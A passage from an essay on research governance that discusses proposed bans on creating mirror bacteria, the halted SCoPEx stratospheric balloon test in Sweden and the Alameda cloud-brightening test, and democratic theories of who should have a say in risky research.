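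At Asilomar in 1975, biologists responded to a possible danger by calling for secure laboratories and weakened bacteria. The 38 reject that approach for mirror bacteria because safeguards could be undone. A researcher could make a strain depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but somebody else could fairly easily remove the safeguard or repeat the method without it. The 38 also see little benefit in making mirror bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell.

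They therefore want authorities to forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders to refuse to pay for it. They also want to block the creation of two precursors, a complete mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. Researchers could still make individual mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells.

The prohibition would stand unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. This makes it a moratorium, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to end it. The 38 did not say who would judge the evidence, and neither did the biologists who called for the 1974 halt.

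### What public bodies have done since

The warning first gained wider support in February 2025, when some of the scientists and guests at the Asilomar anniversary meeting signed an "entreaty", a short public appeal. It said that nobody should create mirror life unless later research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would pose no severe risk. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* counts 27 published entreaties on various subjects. Each needed the names of at least 30 participants, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, or about a tenth of those present. Publication therefore doesn't show that the whole meeting agreed.

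UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The committee consists of independent experts, and it said in a concept note for its report on synthetic biology that the text did not necessarily represent the views of UNESCO's member states.

In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". Its brief, *Mirror Life*, proposes a global forum to define red lines and strengthen monitoring well before anyone can make such an organism. The board advises the Secretary-General and senior UN managers (United Nations, 2025), so no government has to act on the brief.

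On 31 July 2026, RAND, an American policy research institute, published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. In it, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States should commit itself to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects a rival of doing so. They recommend approaching China early, through open scientific collaboration and shared assessments of the risk, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition they fear. This effort could build on the involvement of Tianjin University, which publicised the 2024 warning and has a professor among its authors.

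The National University of Singapore then co-hosted a meeting on 28 and 29 September to develop recommendations. The co-hosts acknowledge in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that no globally binding prohibition exists and that scientists disagree about where to draw the line.

None of these statements is binding, and the rules that do bind researchers come from their funders. The US government and several other American funders have said they will not support research aimed at mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

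Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, warn that refusing to fund mirror bacteria works only if nearly all the large funders join. They estimate that with $500 million to $1 billion, mirror bacteria might be less than ten years away. Hardly any university laboratory could raise that much, but a very rich individual could.

### Whether the call came too early

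Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, thinks limits on early research are premature, though Zhu (2025) agrees that prohibiting dangerous organisms, mirror or natural, "should be uncontroversial". His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far. Since 2016 it has also been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in a cell, and he expects this to take years longer. A mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components, and in 2025 nobody could assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made biological parts.

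Mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down more slowly than ordinary ones and reacts to them more mildly, and researchers are developing dozens as drugs. A mirror ribosome could greatly speed up this work. Zhu also argues that if such distant dangers justify a moratorium, scientists would need precautionary rules for much of chemistry, physics and computer science. He would wait to make rules until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so he thinks governments would still have time to act.

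Other scientists doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, argues in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. A German government committee on biological safety reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to Cuéllar and colleagues. But the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that speakers at a September 2025 workshop still held a range of views about the threat. Researchers can settle part of this disagreement by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but they would have to make a mirror bacterium to confirm how it would spread in the wild.

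Kalra and colleagues oppose adjusting the rules as knowledge grows. They see few reliable warning signs, and think that by the time an experiment first succeeds, it might be too late for any defence. A result from 2026 supports their point about warning signs. Researchers at the University of Minnesota reported building a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Singapore co-hosts do not consider it alive. It is unclear whether SpudCell meets Zhu's condition, and governments could spend years arguing about whether it was time to act.

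Zhu's historical comparison also partly weakens his argument. He says it would have been premature to ban molecular cloning long before anyone used it to produce insulin. Biologists did halt some cloning experiments in 1974, and that didn't prevent cloning from later being used to make insulin. That halt was short, though, while a researcher who agrees to stop today would do so with no foreseeable end.

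### Where a line could go

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts a broad distinction between mirror molecules and anything that can replicate itself. *Mirror life* (2025), a science advice note on the UK government's website, reports that participants in a British roundtable thought regulators needed this distinction to avoid stifling useful research. The distinction doesn't settle what to do about the steps between the two.

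Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, complain that the 38 gave too little guidance on those steps, although two of the five had signed the warning. They want several barriers along the way. Research would stop at each one while scientists and the public weighed the evidence and decided whether to keep the barrier or move it. A good barrier is easy to recognise and marks a difference that people care about. Their model is the line between editing a patient's own cells and editing DNA that children inherit, which was so clear that nobody could dispute that He Jiankui had crossed it.

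The possible stopping points below are in rough order from earliest to latest. The 38 proposed the third, and Evans and colleagues proposed the other five.

| Stopping point | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome built from scratch | Halts progress very early | Also stops useful research that involves no mirror molecules |
| A mirror ribosome | Easy to recognise; chemists could still make other mirror parts | Gives up a faster way to make mirror drugs |
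| A mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Leaves most work on mirror molecules alone | Somebody has to decide how much is enough |
| Mirror machinery inside a membrane | Without an enclosure there is no cell | Investors may already be committed to going further |
| A mirror cell that cannot reproduce | The main danger comes from uncontrolled growth | Scientists would have little reason to make one and stop there |
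| A mirror cell that survives only in the laboratory | Allows study of a living mirror cell | Safeguards can fail, and others can remove them |

Evans and colleagues suggest forbidding the creation of a mirror ribosome for now. At the workshop, Andrew Ellington explained that such a ribosome might lead to a self-copying mixture of molecules, which somebody could then put inside a membrane. Another speaker, Joel Schneider, thought that large technical obstacles might remain even then. A ban on the ribosome would hurt Zhu. The 38's proposal threatened his present work less than his reply suggests, because the two precursors they wanted to block do not include a ribosome on its own.

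Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would start with a moratorium on research that specifically aims to create mirror life. Almost everyone could accept this rule, but whether a scientist breaks it depends on their purpose. If one laboratory built a mirror ribosome to make drugs and another built the same ribosome to make a cell, only the second would break the rule.

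In the other 2025 letter, a RAND scientist objects that decision points restrain only researchers who follow rules. People who want to cause a catastrophe cannot yet do the long and expensive groundwork themselves, but they could use what legitimate laboratories publish. The scientist therefore calls for a wide "firebreak", even if it blocks some useful science. This is a good reason to stop at the ribosome rather than the membrane if the 38 are right about the danger, but if Perrin is right, stopping there would deprive patients of new drugs for very little benefit.

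### Who would draw it

Scientists know best what each step makes possible, but Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some will want to protect their own research. Scientists and bioethicists who propose limits also often assume they know what the public values, according to Evans and colleagues. Evans and colleagues would like the public to have a say at each barrier, perhaps through a group that can make formal recommendations.

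Governments could add a ban on mirror cells to the Biological Weapons Convention, or set legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell. These limits might allow short pieces with a few genes but prohibit stretches resembling a whole genome. Suppliers would then do much of the daily enforcement, though a laboratory could avoid them by making its own DNA.

The people who raised the alarm have so far played a large part in organising the discussion. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee consists of eleven of the 38. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, links the recent warnings to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. These ties give sceptics a reason to ask who chose the speakers, though they don't make the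 warning wrong.

Poorer countries have a particular claim to be heard. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that mirror bacteria could harm them disproportionately. At GESDA's event, a participant asked how the rest of the world could hold twelve states to account if only those twelve could afford the research and they agreed on the red lines among themselves. Two panellists argued that broad benefits had helped keep countries committed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Such benefits may explain why the twelve would keep to an agreement, but they give the other states no way to object if the twelve decide to loosen it.

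### Giving up one's own work

Scientists who ask for restrictions on their own field are easier to believe than most, because people rarely exaggerate the dangers of work that wins them grants. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers from the field call themselves "passionate defenders" of free inquiry who seldom ask for a ban. Dworkin's complaint about Asilomar, that foxes were guarding the chicken coop, has much less force when scientists ask for tighter limits on their own work.

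But the scientists' credibility does not give them a right to bind others. Adamala needed nobody's permission to abandon her own project, but she cannot give up Zhu's project or a patient's chance of a new drug on their behalf. The sacrifice is also unequal. The 38 left most current research unrestricted, including the mirror proteins that one of them, Sebastian Oehm, studies at a company he co-founded. Zhu, who also declares competing interests, would lose about ten years' work if the ban started at the ribosome. Neither group should have the final say on where it starts. The scientists' willingness to stop is a strong reason for a legislature to listen to them, but the right to forbid the work to everyone else would have to come from the legislature.

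### A ban before anyone profits

Cuéllar and colleagues compare mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. By the time governments tried to control atomic energy through the United Nations in 1946, the United States had already used the bomb, and many countries did not want to give up the option of building one. Nobody has a mirror bacterium, and Cuéllar and colleagues know of no one trying to make one. Adam Day of the United Nations University similarly said in Geneva that technologies often get serious regulation only after markets depend on them.

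This advantage applies to the bacterium but much less to the steps leading to it. Companies have already invested in mirror drugs. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, accepts that the risks deserve thought but says in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early". Oehm, who wants the limit set well short of a living cell, warns that research is already eroding some of the possible limits.

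The present restraint is also untested, because nobody could build a mirror bacterium today. Kalra and colleagues expect that some people may want to build one anyway because they reject the warnings, trust their own safeguards or hope for a weapon they can control. A ban on mirror ribosomes would be tested much sooner, because Zhu's laboratory is trying to build one and Zhu has publicly argued against stopping.

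## The stratospheric balloon test in Sweden, stopped by an affected people's objection

The call to ban mirror bacteria came largely from scientists, but the objections to Harvard's planned balloon flight over northern Sweden in 2021 came from three environmental groups and the Saami Council, whose members are Sámi organisations in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Russia. The researchers were working on solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the stratosphere or sea salt into clouds over the ocean. This would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, and the spraying would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling, because the sea salt drops out within days and the stratospheric particles within a few years.

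### A flight with nothing to release

David Keith and Frank Keutsch led Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. They planned to send a balloon up about 20 kilometres, release a small plume of particles and fly back through it to measure what happened. Their platform had never flown, so they first wanted to test its winch, propellers and communications in June 2021. The Keutsch Group said this first flight would carry no particles and no equipment for releasing them. The group estimated that more than 300 stratospheric balloons had flown in 2019, so the flight was fairly routine. The team chose the Esrange space centre near Kiruna partly because the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation could launch that summer and American operators could not. Esrange is in Sápmi, the Sámi homeland.

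Harvard had set up an outside advisory committee in 2019, and the team had promised not to fly without its approval. On 24 February 2021 the committee received an open letter, the Saami Council's *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), which the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and the Swedish branches of Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace also signed. The signatories wanted the flight cancelled and complained that the researchers had arranged it without talking to the government, Swedish scientists or the Sámi. They also objected that almost all the committee's members were Americans or US residents and none were from Sweden.

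Keith disputed part of this. He told Kahn and Levien (2021, *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*) that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and had offered to meet the Council once it raised concerns. The Council declined. Its vice-president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, said a meeting "would be seen as a negotiation", which would suggest that changes to the test could make it acceptable.

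On 31 March the committee recommended suspending equipment flights in Sweden until it had consulted the public there, including indigenous people. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight the same day, in agreement with Harvard. The consultation never took place. The researchers suspended the project in 2023, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing it.

The Saami Council had no legal power over the flight, but its objection worked because a state-owned company controlled the launch and Harvard had committed itself to an advisory process. The objection's role in ending SCoPEx as a whole is less clear. Scientific American attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and indigenous people, but the Swedish decision did not forbid a launch elsewhere, and Keith had said the team was considering the United States.

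### Harm from the flight and harm from the research

The dispute mixed harm from the flight itself with harm from what the research might lead to. The flight could do hardly any harm. The balloon was expected to land where very few people lived, and Larsson-Blind acknowledged that the test posed limited risks. The Council objected mainly to what might follow from the research. The signatories feared changes in the weather that could threaten food and water for billions of people. They also feared "termination shock", a rapid rise in temperature if the spraying stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high, and thought that the hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

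People underneath a dangerous flight have an obvious claim to be asked, however few they are, but if the danger is to the whole world, everyone has a claim. *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* (2021), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, argues that SCoPEx put the people of Sweden at no greater risk than the people of Swaziland, so there was no strong reason to favour local voices. The same reasoning weakens Harvard's position, because if the stakes are global, a committee that Harvard appointed has no special right to approve the research either.

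The committee proposed to consult people in Sweden, which would have been a good response to a local hazard. But the signatories wanted "full, global consensus" before anyone developed the technology, and consultation in Sweden could not have produced that. Their condition was close to a permanent ban, because governments are unlikely to agree unanimously on dimming the sun when they cannot agree on a conference text. The UN climate conference in Antalya closed on 22 November 2026 without agreeing its main decision, after objections from the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026).

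The researchers argued that no single project should have to settle whether geoengineering is ethical or who would govern its use, because that requirement would halt research. The signatories replied that this technology was too dangerous to treat like other research, so those questions had to be settled first. Both positions have some merit. Objecting early makes sense if each successful test makes the next one harder to refuse. But the Kiruna flight committed nobody to releasing particles, let alone cooling the planet, and the committee would have had to approve the next stage separately.

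Part of the Council's objection did not depend on any prediction. Larsson-Blind said that people should adapt to nature, "not the other way around", a view that no measurement of particles could refute. The project's purpose also mattered a great deal. In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's account of the project's end, Shaw and Stock expect the platform to be used for basic stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering. The same equipment could fly over the same land for that research at the same physical risk, but most of the letter's arguments would no longer apply.

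### The people who might need the knowledge

Supporters of the research complained that a small group had blocked knowledge that others might need. The blogger noted that Sweden was the fifth-least vulnerable country to climate change on one index, while the most vulnerable were mainly in sub-Saharan Africa and south Asia. Nobody had consulted people there before postponing the flight. If solar geoengineering works, some of them could die because of the delay, and a desperate government might use it without understanding the consequences. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Solar geoengineering?*, Keutsch said that the research had support among people from more climate-vulnerable countries. Chris Field, who chaired a US National Academies study of the subject, added that research could also show that the idea wouldn't work.

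This is a serious reply, but the researchers had no mandate from people in hot countries either, and those people might not agree with each other. Solar geoengineering might spare them dangerous heat, or it might disrupt the monsoon rains, as the climate activist Greta Thunberg warned. They lost very little from one cancelled flight, since it would have yielded only engineering data. The larger loss was the later experiment, which might have shown scientists how the particles behave.

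In June 2021 the Council wrote to Harvard again, this time with about 30 indigenous organisations from around the world, and asked it to abandon the research altogether. The Harvard philosopher Risse (2023), in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*, argues that such groups deserve unusual weight because future generations cannot take part in the debate and people alive today are tempted to neglect them. He thinks listening to indigenous views of nature is the best available way to correct this neglect. He still supports the research, and advised Harvard to disagree respectfully with the Council and find another site.

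Moving the flight would have respected a claim to decide what happens over Sámi land. The second letter made that claim when it refused consent for geoengineering in or above the signatories' "lands, territories and skies". But it also opposed the technology in ecosystems anywhere, and Larsson-Blind said that indigenous peoples would speak out wherever the test went. Risse's advice therefore gives the Council something like a veto over tests above Sámi land, but only a voice in whether the technology should be tested at all. That seems about right for a flight that could hurt almost nobody, but it would be harder to defend for an experiment large enough to change the weather over several countries.

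### The cloud test in Alameda

Three years later a city council in California stopped a different kind of test. On 2 April 2024 a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda that is now a museum. The team was testing a machine that might one day brighten clouds over the ocean. The experiment was supposed to last months, but city officials shut it down after it had run for about twenty minutes, according to Hiar (2025), in *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show*. The mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, had first read about it in the New York Times.

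Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports that city experts found the spray posed little to no risk. All five council members still voted in June to refuse permission. The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists their concerns, including the lack of notice, the researchers' failure to contact air and water regulators, and how close the spray was to the public, especially young people. The council could act because the city was the museum's landlord and considered the experiment a breach of the lease, whereas Cambridge had needed an ordinance to control its laboratories in 1977.

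Alameda's residents had a better local claim than the Sámi did, because something was actually going into the air near them. But Ashcraft also wanted to know where the technology was "leading to", and records Hiar later obtained suggest this was a good question. If the pilot succeeded, the team planned to create clouds over 3,900 square miles of ocean off North America, Chile or south-central Africa. Its research plan described the expected changes as "readily detectable from space". A text message sent before a meeting with museum officials advised against "scaring them overly".

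The university replied that team members had mentioned possible ocean tests in scientific papers, and that it had no plans for studies that would alter the weather or climate. Daniele Visioni, an atmospheric scientist at Cornell, thought that even the larger test was unlikely to change weather patterns. The records show that the museum test was the first stage of a much bigger programme, but not that the programme was dangerous. The team discussed approaching the city again, but when Hiar's article appeared in July 2025 the mayor knew of no further attempt.

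One of SCoPEx's lead researchers has said that if they tried again, "we won't be open in the same way". A former chair of the advisory committee quotes the remark with alarm in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024). Alameda gives good reason to doubt that less openness would help, because the team there said little in advance and still lost its site. Secrecy may work better for people who don't need a launch centre or museum. The university behind SCoPEx spent years seeking advice and never released any particles, while Make Sunsets, an American company, released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and has also put particles into the air in the United States.

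The former chair also thinks that the committee started too late, several years into SCoPEx, and that some people therefore saw it as a way to justify the project. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, who served on the committee, argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024) that standard or central rules, set in advance, could reduce these conflicts. Researchers would at least know whom they have to ask, and objectors would know whether they could stop an experiment.

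### What governments have decided

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and governments had considered the risks. They made an exception for small studies "in a controlled setting" that would collect specific data and had undergone a thorough environmental assessment. The flight from Kiruna probably would not have conflicted with this decision, since it would have released nothing. Releasing particles is a harder case, because people can disagree about whether the open stratosphere counts as a controlled setting.

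The decision is guidance that no court enforces, and the United States never joined the treaty. But the parties reaffirmed the decision at a later meeting, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, and again in 2024, according to Hassan's *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (2024). In November 2026, the University of Amsterdam publicised an argument by researchers that precaution in international law favours not using solar geoengineering at all. In December 2024, the European Union's scientific advisers had distinguished use from research more clearly, proposing an EU-wide moratorium on use but continued research into the effects.

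The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions* page lists state bans passed in Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025, and similar bills that failed elsewhere. Florida forbids anyone to release chemicals into the air for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, the weather or sunlight. Unlike a funder's rule, this ban also applies to companies using their own money. As with Congress's rider on embryo editing, the legislatures' right to act is clear, but the public debate has been poor. Hiar describes conspiracy theories about the weather, including a congresswoman's false suggestion that geoengineering had caused a deadly flood in Texas. A state ban also can't stop particles released into the stratosphere elsewhere from drifting over Florida.

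In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds risky projects, announced a research programme of more than £50 million that included small outdoor experiments. One proposal was to carry mineral dust into the stratosphere under a balloon and bring it back without releasing any. The agency said that researchers would have to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before an outdoor experiment began. These conditions deal with the complaint in Alameda about notice and with any danger near the site, but they would not have satisfied the Saami Council, which wanted the rest of the world to agree first.

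## Who counts as affected, and who decides that

Harvard's advisory committee had to decide whom the balloon flight affected before it could consult them. It chose the public in Sweden, while the Saami Council wanted the whole world to agree. A vote could not have settled this, because someone would first have had to decide who could vote. Political theorists call the people entitled to take part in a decision the demos, and the difficulty of choosing them democratically the boundary problem.

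Theorists were late to take up the question of how to decide who makes up "the people" in a democracy. The American political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great writers on democracy had hardly discussed it, as Arrhenius (2004) recounts in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. Frederick Whelan gave the question its usual name, the boundary problem, in a 1983 article.

### Why a vote cannot choose its own voters

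Suppose a city wants to vote on whether a laboratory may work with a dangerous virus.

1. People in the next town ask to vote too, since the virus could reach them. Someone must decide whether they belong in the electorate.
2. The city proposes to settle that by a vote. If only its own residents take part, it has already excluded the neighbours. If both towns take part, it has already included them.
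3. A further vote on who may take part in the second one runs into the same difficulty, and so does every vote after that.

Whelan concluded that the boundary is "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically", as quoted in Arash Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). In practice the regress stops because a boundary already exists, set by a war, a treaty or a city charter. Cambridge could vote on recombinant DNA in 1977 because it already had city limits, although nobody had considered escaping bacteria when setting them.

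*Democracy for the 21st Century* (2015) cites the conflict in Northern Ireland as a case where people dispute who should be included in the vote. A treaty could go to voters in Northern Ireland, in the whole United Kingdom or on the whole island of Ireland, and each electorate might give a different answer. In 1998 voters on both sides of the Irish border approved the peace agreement in separate referendums, but the governments had chosen those two electorates.

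Because of the regress, a vote cannot set the first boundary. A principle still might, so some boundaries may be better than others.

### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must have the approval of all. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw problems with it. A city might need one electorate for its schools and another for its zoning, and people who paid more tax could demand more influence. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

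In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin identified a deeper difficulty. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who votes. The next town is at risk from an escaped virus only if the city grants the laboratory a permit, so nobody can say whether its residents should have had a vote until the vote is over.

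Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible result would affect. This greatly widens the electorate, and it widens further because the possible results depend on what is on the ballot. The city could have voted on putting the laboratory beside the next town, or on paying another country to take it, and keeping those options off the ballot also affected people. Once the principle covers everyone whom any option might affect, it includes almost everyone on earth.

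Critics treat this as proof that the principle is wrong, but Goodin accepts it, though he qualifies it in later work. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, concedes that most people dismiss a worldwide franchise as unrealistic, but points out that votes for everyone also came late within countries, after people had limited the arbitrary power of rulers and made them answer to somebody. For research, this history suggests starting with steps a laboratory could take now, such as reporting its accidents abroad, insuring itself against claims by foreign victims and accepting outside inspection. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, adds that even if everybody could vote, there should be limits on what they may vote about.

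*Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* quotes the best-known counterexample, from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to a woman. Her choice matters enormously to all four, and to anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, but nobody thinks she and the four men should vote on whom she marries.

The example shows that being affected is not enough to give someone a vote, but not what else is needed. A rejected suitor loses something he hoped for but had no claim to, whereas a neighbour who catches a virus from a laboratory loses health she already had a claim to. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the related objection that arguments from affectedness don't specify what the wrong is. A virologist whose rival publishes first and a passer-by killed by the rival's virus are both affected by the rival's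 experiment.

Some defenders count only important interests, or those that matter to justice. Counting only important interests would exclude the beaten virologist in most cases, but not the suitors, since few things matter more to people than marriage. Counting only interests that people have a claim to would exclude both. But then people get a vote because they have a claim, and the effect only shows that the claim is at stake.

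### Everyone bound

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds. It gives the suitors no say in whom the woman marries, because she isn't giving them orders. A familiar justification for the principle is that people whom a state can punish for breaking its laws should help make them.

Under this principle, the people bound by a rule get a vote on it. That protects people much better against rules than against the risks of dangerous research. If a state forbids a virus experiment, it binds its own virologists, who can vote. But if it permits the experiment, foreigners who might die in an outbreak get no vote, because the state has given them no orders.

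Abizadeh argues that even this principle extends beyond borders. He assumes that a democratic state owes everyone it coerces a justification, which has to include a real chance to take part in the decision. Border controls coerce foreigners, with fences, police dogs, detention and deportation, so the state owes them a part in deciding how it controls its borders. He concludes that the demos is "in principle unbounded". He thinks states need permission from institutions in which outsiders also take part to control their borders alone, but he doesn't want to abolish borders.

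David Miller, an Oxford political theorist, replied that immigration controls are not coercive. He distinguishes forcing people to do a particular thing from preventing them from doing one thing while leaving other options open, and a traveller turned away by one country can usually go to another. Abizadeh answered him in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), but his original article had already argued that coercion subjects one person to another's will even when it leaves her plenty of choices, which is why a slave with a generous master is still not free. James (2021), in *Legitimidade democrática e fronteiras coercivamente impostas*, disputes every step of Abizadeh's argument, including the claim that border laws coerce all foreigners. That claim seems too strong, since Norway's border laws hardly coerce a farmer in Peru who never thinks of visiting Norway.

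If Abizadeh is right, foreign scientists should have a say in any research ban that a state enforces against them. But his argument doesn't cover people abroad whom a state merely endangers, so it doesn't resolve the odd result about pandemics.

Miller makes a broader objection to both principles in *Democracy's Domain* (2009). He argues that democracy works well when its members trust each other and expect to go on deciding things together, and that an electorate assembled for a single decision would lack both. The objection has some merit, although people already belong to many electorates at once. Dahl counted 1,467 separate political bodies in the New York region.

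Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, thinks the all-affected principle misunderstands democracy. He sees a democracy as a group of people acting together, so it includes only those who can act, which excludes many beings that have interests. He would put more weight on what a group may permissibly do than on who decides. A householder can paint her kitchen without her neighbours' votes, but she may not burn down their houses even if her family votes for it. By the same reasoning, a city need not let the next town vote on its laboratory, but it must not put the town in serious danger.

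This is probably the best answer to Nozick's example. It works well for plain harm but less well for risk. Every laboratory that handles germs creates some danger for strangers, and reasonable people disagree about how much is permissible. Somebody has to set the limit, and people outside the city can then ask why they had no part in setting it.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Both principles, as usually stated, sort people into those who have a vote and those who don't. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose instead that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. People with roughly equal stakes, such as citizens in a national election, would get equal votes. It then matters less exactly who is included, because someone who is barely affected would have too little power to change the result much.

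There is also a small theorem about weighting votes by each person's stake in the outcome. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that counts a gain for more when it goes to somebody badly off. In a choice between x and y, that person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, the size of the difference the choice makes to her. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the option with the higher sum of f(I) over the whole population wins, because the winners' total gain, measured by f, must be larger than the losers' total loss.

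Suppose ten patients would each gain 50 units from a clinical trial, and 300 neighbours would each lose one unit. The trial loses by 300 to 10 if all votes count equally, but wins by 500 to 300 if votes are weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, study how bad the winner of an ordinary vote can be. Without further assumptions there is no limit, since a majority who hardly care can outvote a minority whose lives depend on the result. They show that weighting votes by voters' stakes can limit how bad the winner is.

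In an invented example, an experiment on a virus has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 1% of the world's 8 billion people. That is a one-in-a-million chance of 80 million deaths, or 80 expected deaths. Each of the 20 people working in the laboratory also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from an accident there.

| | People | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths |
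|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory workers | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Everyone else | 8 billion | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

If each outsider has one vote, each worker should have 10,000. The workers would then have 200,000 votes, twice as many as a city of 100,000 people. But the outsiders would have 8 billion, 40,000 times the workers' total, and the whole population of the United States would have about 4% of the votes. So if the right to decide depends on stakes, neither the workers nor the city nor the country has a good claim to decide alone.

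Fung and Gray mention a version of the all-affected principle that gives equal votes to everyone affected above some threshold, which would change the answer completely. Even a threshold as low as a one-in-a-million risk of death would exclude all 8 billion outsiders. The twenty workers would then decide whether to run an experiment with 80 expected deaths, nearly all of them among people without a vote.

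The example so far leaves out the research's possible benefits. Suppose the experiment also has a one-in-500,000 chance of producing a vaccine that stops an equally deadly natural pandemic. The experiment would then be expected to save 160 lives and kill 80 people, so each outsider would gain as much on balance as she stood to lose before. Her vote would have the same weight, but she should now cast it for the experiment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make the general point that stakes measure how much a decision matters to people, and that a vote is still needed to find out which option they prefer.

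They would not give virologists extra votes for understanding the odds, because technical knowledge does not give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Experts may persuade the voters instead. That is sensible for a national debate, but 8 billion people cannot study the evidence on every experiment.

A common objection to unequal votes is that they make citizens unequal. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that a procedure which gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal one, but argues that weights based on different stakes need not create a hierarchy. This seems right as long as the weights change from one decision to the next, so that a person whose vote has little weight in the decision about the virus may have a lot in one about a hospital in her own town.

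Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare weighting votes by stakes with a proposal from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it among decisions. Nobody would have to measure stakes, but most people would use their votes on the matters that affect them most. Decisions about a laboratory that very slightly endangers everyone would then be left to the few who work in it or live beside it.

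The main weakness of the stake-weighted vote is that stakes are hard to measure. If the true chance of a pandemic were one in 10,000, the expected deaths would be 8,000 and the workers' share of the votes would shrink a hundredfold. Whoever estimates the risk therefore also decides how much each voter counts, and for a new experiment the laboratory often makes that estimate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that rough knowledge of stakes is enough and that the principle is only a guide. A rough estimate would be enough in this example because the outsiders' total is so much larger.

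### A say, a vote and a veto

People who demand "a say" in research can mean three very different things:

- a say in the strict sense, which is a right to speak before the decision and to get an answer
- a vote, which is a share in making the decision
- a veto, which is the power to stop the research alone, whatever everyone else wants

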